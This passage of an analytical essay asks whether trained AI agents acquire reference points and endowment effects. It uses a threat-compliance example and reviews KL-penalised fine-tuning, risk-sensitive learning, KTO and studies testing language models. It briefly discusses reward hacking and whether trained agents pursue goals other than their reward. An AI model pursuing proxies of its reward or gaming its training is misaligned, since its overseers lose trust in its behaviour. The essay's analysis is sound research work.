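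Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, had defended incomplete preferences against a different charge, that they let an agent make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. It might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the album, because it has already turned down the egg with a dollar. An agent that had the album from the start might still swap it for the egg. The rule therefore makes the agent's choice depend on what it has turned down in the past, not on what it holds.

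The extra dollar also helps to tell incomplete preferences from loss aversion. Either can make an agent refuse a swap, even with a dollar added. So a tester should let an agent that has neither item choose between them, with a dollar added to one. If the agent values the items about equally and is merely loss averse, it will take the one with the dollar, because both options are gains. If it can't compare them, the dollar may make no difference.

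### Caution about one's own values

An agent can know the odds but be unsure how much it values the thing at stake. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, suppose that such an agent considers several utility functions and judges each option by the least favorable one. They call this *Cautious Utility*. Chapman and colleagues think this theory, mentioned earlier, fits their data.

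Suppose someone thinks a mug may be worth $1 or $2. When buying, they fear it's worth only $1, so they won't pay more than that. When selling, they fear it's worth $2, so they won't accept less. Their selling price is twice their buying price, even though they aren't loss averse about money and are indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing $10. If they instead judged each option by the most favorable utility function, they would pay up to $2 for the mug and sell it for as little as $1.

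In the running example, suppose G may be worth anything from 5 to 15. A cautious agent that lacks G treats taking G as a gain of only 5, so it complies when 20p is above 5, which means p is above 0.25. If it holds G, it treats giving G up as a loss of 15, so it complies when 20p is above 15, which means p is above 0.75. The agent with inertia has the same two thresholds.

Here too, the gap depends on a reference point. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define their model on changes from a reference point, as prospect theory does. If the agent instead applied the same caution to final outcomes, it would value ending up with G at 5 wherever it started, and both thresholds would be 0.25.

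| Agent | "Do not take G" | "Give up G" |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only to what is clearly better | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chooses at random when neither option is clearly better | Gives in half the time from 0.25 to 0.75 | The same |
| Is cautious about changes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Is cautious about final outcomes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under Cautious Utility, unlike inertia, the agent can rank any two options, even when it can't keep what it has. Cautious Utility also predicts that information will narrow the gap. If the agent hears that G is worth 10 and gives this report half the weight, its range of values for G shrinks to between 7.5 and 12.5, and its thresholds become 0.375 and 0.625. Ordinary loss aversion gives no reason to expect this, because an agent that is sure what G is worth still counts its loss double.

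The evidence from people mostly fits. In the studies that Horowitz and McConnell compared, the gap between buying and selling prices was widest for things people rarely buy, such as public goods, and narrowest for forms of money. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add that experienced traders show less of an endowment effect for goods they often trade. Weaver and Frederick found that the gap shrank when people learned that the market price lay between the two prices, but grew when they heard of a very high or very low price. A loss-aversion theory could explain these patterns only by assuming that the pain of losing an object varies with what people know about its price.

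### Reputation

The running example assumes that complying ends the matter. In practice, a target may refuse because it expects more demands. Suppose giving in invites n further demands of the same size, the agent would concede those too, and refusing once would prevent them all. Giving in then costs 10(1 + n) in total, and refusing costs 20p on average. Refusing pays as long as

20p < 10(1 + n),

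so the threshold is (1 + n)/2. With no further demands it is 1/2, as before. A single further demand raises it to 1, and with two the agent should refuse even if the harm is certain. If there is only a 40 percent chance of one further demand, the threshold is 0.7.

The same calculation applies to deterrent demands if obeying them also invites more demands. The thresholds differ only if the threatener learns more from one kind of concession than from the other. If handing over G leads to another demand but leaving G alone doesn't, the threshold is 1 for handing it over and 1/2 for leaving it alone. This matches the common view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but the difference arises because the agent is comparing the loss of two goods with the loss of one, not because it weighs losses more than gains. A tester can remove this motive by making the encounter anonymous and final,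 provided the agent believes that it is.

Bargaining can also favor agents that really become attached to what they own. Suppose a seller values a mug at $5, a buyer values it at $10, and they split the difference at $7.50. If owning the mug made the seller value it at $8, the price would be $9. The seller would lose some sales to buyers who value the mug at between $5 and $8, but would get a higher price from the rest. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003), in *Learning to Like What You Have*, argue that evolution favors people with an endowment effect because it improves their bargaining position. Carmichael and MacLeod (1998), in *Fair Territory*, found that the successful agents in their evolutionary model of bargaining were loss averse and showed an endowment effect.

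In these models, the advantage comes from bargaining, but owners value the object more because they own it, so the result is a true reference point. When a stranger makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for a mug, a seller who is only haggling has no reason to ask for more than $5, but one who has become attached to the mug will still want $8.

### Respect for possession

When two animals want the same territory, each can fight or yield. Suppose an animal gains 10 points from the territory and loses 20 from an injury. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the territory or being injured, for an average of −5. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the territory and get 5 each. Biologists call this the Hawk–Dove game, in which hawks always fight and doves always yield.

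In a third strategy, which the biologist John Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", an animal fights if it holds the territory and yields if it is the intruder. If everyone does this and each animal is the holder half the time, nobody is injured and the average payoff is 5. An animal that always fights would get 10 as the holder and −5 as the intruder, for an average of 2.5. One that always yields would get 5 and 0, which also averages 2.5. So an animal does better by following the rule if everyone else does. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) uses the same game to connect possession with legal property.

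A territory is worth 10 to a bourgeois animal whether the animal is the holder or the intruder. The animal looks attached to the territory it holds because it defends it, and it does so because it expects intruders to back down. The opposite rule, under which intruders fight and holders yield, would be just as stable with these payoffs. Under that rule, the same animal would do best by giving up its territory to any challenger.

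Suppose a threatener in the running example follows the bourgeois rule. He carries out 90 percent of his threats against agents that try to take G but only 10 percent of those against agents that already hold it. An agent with state utilities obeys "do not take G" and defies "give up G". Its threshold is 1/2 for both demands, and only the chance of harm differs. So to measure the threshold, a tester has to vary the chance of harm, not just record which demands the agent obeys.

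Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, uses a model loosely based on this game to explain the endowment effect. He treats the effect as respect for private property that can arise without courts or police, and points out that many species recognize whoever already occupies a territory. If this respect is only a response to how others behave, an agent should stop favoring the holder once it knows possession has no effect on the chance of a fight. If evolution or a habit learned in training has made the agent value possession for its own sake, it has a reference point and will still defend what it holds more strongly than it would try to acquire the same thing.

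## Can training create a reference point that nobody wrote into the reward?

A program can learn to favor possession even when its reward is a state utility. Suppose it trains against threateners who follow the bourgeois rule, so they usually punish agents for taking G but rarely for keeping it. As before, the program gets the most reward by obeying "do not take G" and refusing "give up G".

At least two policies do this. One works out the chance of harm and gives in when that chance is above 1/2. The other ignores the chance of harm, keeps whatever it holds and leaves everything else alone. Both earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't determine which one the program learns.

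The two policies behave differently if the program later meets threateners who carry out 30 percent of all their threats. The first policy refuses both demands. The second obeys "do not take G" but refuses "give up G", even though the outcomes and probabilities are the same, so it has a reference point that nobody wrote into the reward.

### The training reward and the trained agent

Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, has argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained agent. During training, reward strengthens whatever in the program led to it, so the trained agent may aim at something that merely tended to come with reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the dispute that followed. Turner thinks reward becomes the target only under narrow conditions, while the pseudonymous writer gwern replied that it is the target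 for a broad range of learning algorithms. The post includes a request for proofs or experiments that would show for which algorithms reward is the target.

Part of the disagreement is about words. A training algorithm can select for reward without producing a policy that seeks reward, just as the algorithm above could produce a policy that seeks to keep things. But reward-seeking is easier to imagine in language models, because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency.

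*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the success metric used to train it. If training stops before deployment, the agent keeps choosing actions, but the metric no longer corrects it. An agent that keeps learning is still corrected, so the possession habit above could disappear. At a 30 percent chance of harm, taking G is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and leaving it is worth 0, so the program would learn to take G if it sometimes tried taking it.

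If a trained agent pursues its reward, the earlier results apply, and it has a reference point only if the reward has one. If the agent doesn't pursue its reward, we also have to look at how it was trained.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first and then fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning. The model's policy gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss a common objective for this stage:

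expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the *reference policy*, typically the model before fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that π gives, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given drift.

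*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + c = 0,

where r(y) is the reward and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is another constant. So the tuned model keeps the reference probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

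Suppose the reference policy complies with a demand 10 percent of the time, complying earns 1 more unit of reward than refusing, and β = 1. The reference odds of complying are 1 to 9. Tuning multiplies them by e, about 2.72, which makes them about 0.30 to 1, so the tuned model complies about 23 percent of the time. Always complying would earn more reward, but the penalty would be log 10, or about 2.3, which is more than the extra reward.

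The reference policy can favor yielding just as easily as refusing:

| Reference policy complies | Tuned model complies, if complying earns 1 more | Tuned model complies, if refusing earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |

Changing π₀ changes the choice between the same outcomes, so π₀ acts partly like a reference point. But it is a policy rather than a state of the world. The penalty doesn't count losing G or suffering the harm as a loss, and a model that used to give in readily will keep giving in more often than its reward warrants. Korbak and colleagues interpret π₀ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On that reading, π₀ is more like a strong initial opinion than like the endowment effect, in which people value a mug more because they own it.

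We can work out how this affects the running example. Complying earns 20p − 10 more than refusing, so the tuned model complies at least half the time when

p ≥ 1/2 + (β/20) × log(reference odds of refusing).

With β = 1, the threshold is 0.61 if the reference policy complies 10 percent of the time and 0.39 if it complies 90 percent of the time. Possession doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects the threshold only if the reference policy already complies with the two demands at different rates.

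Suppose it does, and before tuning the model obeys "do not take G" 60 percent of the time but "give up G" only 20 percent of the time. With β = 1, if complying earns 1 more in both cases, the tuned model complies about 80 percent and 40 percent of the time. Tuning multiplies the odds of complying with each demand by e, so the odds remain six times as high for the first demand as for the second. The penalty therefore preserves a gap that existed before tuning. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the model complies almost every time with either demand.

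Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, however small its advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a related effect in training with noisy rewards. In that model, the share of bad responses tends toward 0 or 1 without a KL penalty, while any positive penalty leads to a stable mixture of good and bad responses. If the penalty is very small, almost all the responses can still be bad.

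### When the reference policy moves

Developers can replace the reference policy during training. *ARMOR* (2026) resets it to the best model so far, and the penalty then discourages departures from that model rather than the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start.

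After each reset, the same reward shifts the policy again, starting from the new reference. In the example above, the compliance rate rises from 10 to 23 percent, then to 45, 69 and 86 percent, if training reaches the best policy each time. The penalty stops counting earlier changes, as it does with the stepwise inaction baseline. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by the round number gives the same result in the ideal case. In the experiments, however, resets did better than this schedule. *Gradient Regularization* attributes the difference to resets keeping the model near good responses it had already found.

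Some developers leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent large-scale methods that train successfully without it, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration. Omitting the penalty doesn't necessarily remove the starting policy's influence on the model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no explicit KL penalty. Models trained this way learned the new tasks and lost little of their earlier abilities, while models trained on fixed example answers lost much more. How far a model drifted from its original policy,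 measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot.

This happens because reinforcement learning of this kind samples responses from the model itself and reweights them, so a response the model almost never gives has little chance to earn reward. When several responses would succeed, training therefore tends to settle on a policy close to the original.

For example, suppose a model answers a threat by refusing 60 percent of the time, complying 20 percent and writing nonsense 20 percent. The reward is 1 for any sensible answer and 0 for nonsense. Of the policies that always earn the reward, the closest to the original model refuses 75 percent of the time and complies 25 percent. Refusing and complying earn the same reward, but the model still refuses three times as often as it complies, just as it did before training. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test responses to threats, but their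 result gives a reason to expect a model to keep its earlier preferences among answers that earn the same reward.

### Learning faster from bad surprises

Many reinforcement-learning programs keep an estimate v of an option's value and, after each outcome x, usually adjust it in proportion to the surprise, x − v. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) multiply this adjustment by 1 − κ when the outcome is better than expected and by 1 + κ when it is worse. With κ = 1/3, a bad surprise changes the estimate twice as much as a good one of the same size.

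This resembles loss aversion with λ = 2, but the two have different effects. Consider an option that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The estimate settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

10 − v = 2 × (v − 0), so v = 3.33.

Ordinary learning would give 5. But if an option always gives 10, the estimate settles at 10, because there are then no more surprises. The estimate for a certain loss of 10 likewise settles at −10, not −20. The rule therefore penalizes uncertainty relative to what the agent has come to expect, but doesn't penalize outcomes that are certain.

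In the running example, the agent that complies ends up with a certain utility of 0. If it refuses, it ends up with 10, or with −10 if the harm occurs. Its estimate for refusing settles where

(1 − p) × (10 − v) = 2p × (v + 10).

The agent is indifferent at p = 1/3, where v = 0. If the reward measures changes instead, an agent that already holds G gets −10 for complying and 0 or −20 for refusing. Each of these rewards is 10 lower than before, so the threshold is still 1/3. The agent is easier to threaten than one that learns in the ordinary way, but the difference is the same under both demands, so it isn't an endowment effect.

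Training can seem to have created a reference point if getting G is uncertain. Suppose an attempt to take G succeeds 80 percent of the time and nobody makes a threat. The attempt is worth 8 on average, but the agent's estimate settles at 6.67. Keeping G is certain, so the agent estimates the value of keeping it at 10. A tester can remove the difference by guaranteeing that the attempt succeeds.

Neuneier and Mihatsch's experiment shows how the rule can combine with switching costs. Their program could hold cash or invest in an artificial stock whose price tended to rise, with a growing risk of a sudden fall. Buying the stock incurred a transaction cost. With κ = 0.3, the program bought less readily, but its policy didn't change if it had already invested. It also became more cautious about shares it held only at κ = 0.8. Keeping shares avoided the cost of buying them, which at κ = 0.3 could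 have made the program look as if it valued its shares more because it owned them.

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the two fixed weights with a smooth curve. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, they show that the estimate settles at

mean + (b/2) × variance,

where a negative b makes the agent cautious. With b = −1, outcomes with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 have an estimated value of 8. If the variance is zero, the estimate is 10, so here too the agent pays no penalty for a certain loss.

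Psychologists use the same kind of rule to describe people. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a model of human learning with separate rates for good and bad surprises. The paper interprets a higher rate for bad surprises as greater sensitivity to "losses or non-rewards". This is reasonable when each choice pays 0 or 1, but we can't infer that the same person would demand extra to give up a mug.

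A designer can also make an agent respond less than proportionally to large surprises. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applies a utility function to the surprise and reproduces features of prospect theory, including different attitudes to risk for gains and losses. Its learning rule fits human choices better than the ordinary one does. The reference point here is the agent's current estimate, which is closer to Kőszegi and Rabin's reference point, based on expectations, than to one based on what the agent already has.

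### Prospect theory in the training objective

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the founders of prospect theory. The method trains a language model on responses that people have labeled desirable or undesirable. It uses prospect theory to describe how people judge the model's output, not how the model values its own gains and losses.

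The "reward" of a response y in this method is

r = log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

or how much more likely the response has become since the reference model. The unit is the *nat*, and a rise of one nat multiplies the probability by e. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the two models, also in nats. For a desirable response, the value is

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For an undesirable response, it is λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)), so the model gains value by making that response less likely.

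In the earlier example, tuning raised the probability of complying from 10 to 23 percent, an increase of 0.84 nats in log probability. The reference point is the KL divergence, which is only 0.07, so complying is 0.77 above it. If complying is labeled desirable, this counts as a gain whether complying meant giving up G or leaving it alone. By contrast, *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, notes that the reference point in prospect theory might be a person's current wealth.

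The method doesn't have to include loss aversion either. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples equal or somewhat greater total weight. When they tried λ_D = 0.5 with λ_U = 1, which weights undesirable examples twice as heavily, scores fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics problems. They suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight might still work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

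Even unequal weights match loss aversion only imperfectly during training, because the weight depends on the label. A desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even when its probability is below the reference point.

The reference point does affect learning. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, the two scores fell by about 4 points each. Because the S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, the model learns most from responses near z₀ and little from those far above or below it. Moving z₀ therefore changes which examples have the most influence. Developers still use the method, for instance to make reasoning models more factual in *MR-Align* (2025). However, the method's name is no reason to expect a model trained this way to try to keep what it has.

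A designer could put prospect theory into an agent's objective by applying the value function to its return. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, would also distort the probabilities. Suppose the designer leaves out that distortion and diminishing sensitivity, sets the reference point at a return of zero, and counts losses twice as much as gains (λ = 2).

If the return is the utility of the final state, complying is worth 0 and refusing is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, so the threshold is 1/3 for both demands. If the return is the change in utility since the start, the threshold for "do not take G" is still 1/3. But for an agent that starts with G, complying is worth −20 and refusing is worth −40p, so the threshold for "give up G" is 1/2. The value function is the same in both cases, and the two thresholds differ only when the designer measures the return from what the agent started with.

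### Rewards scaled by comparison

Many current methods for training language models on reasoning tasks sample a group of responses to the same prompt and score each against the others. The version in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) computes

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the scores are +0.58 and −1.73. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones in both groups, but a wrong answer counts for more when the model usually succeeds, which might resemble a reaction to disappointed expectations. Subtracting the mean has the effect described earlier for subtracting an average. With rewards of 0 and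 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt rather than which answer it learns to prefer.

The same method also limits how much one update can change the probability of a response, to 28 percent upward for above-average responses and 20 percent downward for below-average ones. Good results can therefore produce larger changes than bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion.

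Scaling can distort choices when rewards have more than two values. Suppose the harm in the running example is −100 instead of −20. Refusing is worth 10 − 100p, so the agent should comply when p is above 0.1. Suppose also that it learns from groups of two in which one response refuses and the other complies. The better response always scores +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the difference. Refusing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below 0.5, which raises the threshold for complying from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent becomes much less sensitive to the severity of the threat, but again equally so under both demands.

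A designer might instead scale rewards by what the agent started with. In one variant of his trading experiment, He divided gains by the program's initial balance. Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change the best policy within a run. But suppose the designer divides only the value of G by the starting balance and leaves the harm unscaled. An agent that starts with a balance of 2 then values G at 5 and has a threshold of 1/4, whereas one that starts with 1 has a threshold of 1/2. If both have the same balance when they face the threat, the starting balance acts as a reference point, though it still doesn't matter who holds G.

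A comparison with another agent could also supply a reference point. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) reduced an agent's reward when its total over the last two rounds was lower than its partner's. In a repeated game with one large prize and one small one, pairs of agents with this penalty learned to take turns sooner. They call the penalty loss aversion, but an agent can incur it without losing anything if its partner gains more. If the threatener ends up with G whenever the agent complies, the agent falls equally far behind whether it gives G up or never takes it.

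### Human text and human ratings

Language models learn from text written by people, who often treat what they hold as a reference point. A model that predicts such text well may learn that owners ask high prices and that governments resist giving up land, but also that people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. If the model acts as it predicts a person would, it can show an endowment effect even though nobody rewarded it for one. When developers use this model as the reference policy, a KL penalty helps preserve this behavior.

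A reference point can also come from human ratings. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that the choice of raters and the instructions they receive can introduce unintended bias. They also cite two studies in which pairs of raters agreed only 68 and 72 percent of the time.

In the standard version of this method, the odds that people prefer one response to another are e raised to the difference in reward. Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer refusing the demand "give up G", but raters split evenly over "do not take G". The reward model then scores refusal about 1 point higher than compliance for the first demand and scores the two equally for the second. If the reference policy refuses both demands half the time and β = 1, the tuned model refuses "give up G" 73 percent of the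 time and "do not take G" 50 percent, matching the raters' split. The reward now depends on who held G, though no designer chose this.

Lowering β weakens a habit that the model inherited from its reference policy, provided the reward favors the same answer under both demands. But it strengthens a habit that came from the raters. With β = 0.1, the model in the last example refuses "give up G" more than 99.9 percent of the time and still refuses "do not take G" only half the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* points out that a KL penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but doesn't repair the reward.

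## What have tests of AI systems found?

Researchers have mostly tested trained models for reference points by reusing experiments designed for people. They ask language models to price mugs, accept or refuse bets, and choose between jobs. Few of these experiments keep the outcomes fixed and vary only the starting point, so a model can look biased without having a reference point.

### Buying and selling prices

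Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked four open language models to price ordinary objects such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella. In one prompt, the model had just received the object and stated the lowest price it would accept. In the other, it did not own the object and stated the highest price it would pay. Both prompts used the same deliberately neutral descriptions.

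People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, but all four models' selling prices were lower than their buying prices. For Qwen3-4B, the average selling price was $5.17 and the average buying price was $7.89.

This compares Sellers with Buyers, so the final outcomes differ by the value of the object. The wealth effect should raise the selling price, but here the selling price is lower than the buying price. Sugden's approximation gives 1 − 7.89/5.17, or about −0.53, meaning Qwen3-4B would offer 53 cents less for a typical object for every extra dollar it had. That is hard to believe, so a single ranking of final outcomes doesn't explain these prices well.

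Either the model values things less once it owns them, or its prices don't reflect what it values. The second seems more likely, because the prices depend heavily on wording. Tak and colleagues suspected that the model associated the word "sell" with getting rid of something, so they tried two other selling prompts. In one, the model had bought the object and wanted to get rid of it, and its price was $3.84. In the other, the object was a gift that someone else wanted to buy, and the price was $4.13. Both are even lower than the original selling price. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may quote a fair price instead of looking after their own interests.

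The researchers also steered the models toward emotions, by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a vector to the models' internal activations. In people, sadness tends to lower selling prices and raise buying prices, while disgust tends to lower both.

| Qwen3-4B | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Sadness, in the prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 |
| Sadness, in the activations | $5.21 | $9.95 |
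| Disgust, in the prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Disgust, in the activations | $4.12 | $10.14 |

Steering changed the size of the gap, from $1.64 to $6.02, but never its direction.

If the unsteered prices are accurate, the model would be easier to compel than to deter. Under threat of a $10 fine, it would give up a typical object once the chance of the fine passed 52 percent, but it would refrain from taking one only if the chance passed 79 percent. I wouldn't rely on this forecast, because the prices change so much with the wording.

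*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also compares selling with buying, so it has the same weakness. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) uses a better design, in which the model receives one of two food items and can swap it for the other. The same two outcomes are available whichever item it starts with. But the model answers as a simulated member of a particular society, such as the Aché, so its choice may reflect its beliefs about those people.

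### Bets with possible losses

Other studies measure λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, by offering models bets on coin flips. Tak and colleagues used flips with possible wins and losses of $5 to $14. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its λ was close to 1. Several models that answered without reasoning apparently became more willing to bet as the possible losses grew, which makes no sense as a preference.

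Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between coin flips and sure amounts, with stakes of £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times, treating each run as a separate participant. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all well below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Five models followed expected value closely, taking the bet at least 94 percent of the time when it was worth more on average and at most 10 percent when it was worth less.

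A model's loss aversion, λ, can also change with what it has just read. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, running each 100 times per condition. ChatGPT's λ was 1.09 with no abstract to read. It rose to 1.79 after ChatGPT read the abstract of a review that put the human average at 1.96, and was 1.04 after an abstract that put the human figure at 1.07. Qwen's λ differed in the same direction but much less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to telling them to copy the paper. But the first abstract presents loss aversion as a bias, and ChatGPT still showed more of it after reading that abstract.

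In the running example, if λ applies equally to G and the harm, and the agent codes them separately, the threshold for "give up G" stays at 0.50 and the threshold for "do not take G" is 1/(2λ).

| Source of the estimate | λ | p* for "do not take G" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of Marks and Vollberg's nine models | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT-4o, no reading | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Highest of Marks and Vollberg's nine models | 1.59 | 0.31 |
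| ChatGPT-4o, after the abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.79 | 0.28 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's median student | 2.25 | 0.22 |

So a single abstract could move ChatGPT most of the way from hardly any gap between the two demands to the gap expected in a person. This assumes that a λ measured with small sums of money carries over to objects and threats, which these studies didn't test. The experiments also didn't vary what the model started with, so while a λ near 1 for money is evidence against general loss aversion, the model could still value particular things more because it already holds them.

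### Gains, losses and the story around them

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, reports that prospect theory often predicts how language models handle risk. He gave five models a series of stories, each with three options that average 0.5 points: a sure 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point, or a one-in-four chance of 2 points. Each story had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 25 times.

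The largest effect came from a story about a championship game with two minutes left. The models chose the riskiest option 85.6 percent of the time when the team was 15 points behind and 0.8 percent of the time when the score was tied. In the tied game, they usually took the safe option.

A coach who cared only about winning might do the same. With the score tied, the safe option guarantees a lead, while the riskiest one fails three times in four. At 15 points down, a safe half-point can't prevent a loss, so gambling risks little. Because the two versions describe different games, a reference point isn't needed to explain the result.

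The border dispute is a better test because both versions give the model, as leader of State A, the same options with the same numbers. In both, State B has occupied land that State A claims. The models sent troops to confront State B 74.8 percent of the time in the loss version and 32.5 percent of the time in the gain version, and otherwise negotiated. This looks like a reference point, but an agent with state utilities could also care about two details found only in the loss version, that the land rightfully belongs to State A and that State A will lose it permanently unless it acts.

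The other stories don't show a consistent pattern. Models responded similarly to the gain and loss versions of the stories about a merger and a trade route. In a story about changing careers, they took risks 57 percent of the time in the gain version and 12 percent in the loss version, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. Of their 400 answers, 396 expressed indifference between the options, and when he made the models choose, they always took the sure option. He concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. But o3's sample answers count each gain or loss at face value, which makes the three options equal. The result shows that the models can do the arithmetic, not that they have no reference point when the problem has no story.

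### Keeping the current option

Studies of status quo bias come closer to the test we need, because they can offer the same two options and change only which one is current. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports a study that did this with 1,100 people who talked to a chatbot. In one scenario, a professor chooses between a prestigious college on the East Coast and a less prestigious one on the West Coast with a better chance of tenure. Some participants read that they already worked at the first college, some that they worked at the second, and some that they had just graduated and had offers from both.

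The participants tended to favor whichever option was current. Models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced this pattern when given each person's demographic details and conversation. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a larger study with 1,648 people, also found that a demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of the biases. The models' predictions reproduced this effect too, and the GPT-4 family predicted people's decisions better than GPT-5 did.

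In both studies, the models were predicting what people would choose. A model can correctly predict that most professors will stay where they are and still recommend moving, so these results don't show whether the models themselves favor the status quo.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each question twice, once with wording that might trigger a bias and once without. For questions about judgment, the trigger moved the average answer by 4.3, 7.7 and 2.7 points respectively on a 100-point scale. These averages combine status quo bias with three other biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, so the effect of status quo bias alone could be larger, smaller or absent.

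*CogBias* also found that, on a set of opinion questions, the three models picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, when chance would give about 37 percent. This tendency could affect any status quo test. In Pilli and Nallur's college scenario, for example, "remain" comes first whichever college is current, so a model that preferred the first option would seem to have a strong status quo bias. Testers can avoid this by listing the current option first in half the trials and second in the other half.

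Staying put also usually requires no action. People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. A model with this bias would keep its current job, but it would also let a standing order take its money. The college scenario can't separate omission bias from a bias toward staying put, and *CogBias* doesn't include omission bias among its four judgment biases. Moving across the country also has drawbacks, so even a professor with no reference point might reasonably stay.

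### Loss aversion written into the reward

As in the gridworld experiments, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla built the comparison into the reward themselves, by penalizing agents for falling behind their partners. They trained 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 rounds on their turn-taking game. Agents with the penalty learned to take turns reliably much sooner than agents without it, which needed more than 100,000 rounds and settings that weighted future rewards very heavily. People playing the game needed about 25 rounds.

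This is useful evidence about what such a penalty does, but it can't show whether agents become loss averse on their own. The agents also didn't start with anything they could lose.

### Models under threat

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how models respond to threats from each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

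The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. To tell whether the threats had any effect, we would need to know how often models de-escalated without a threat.

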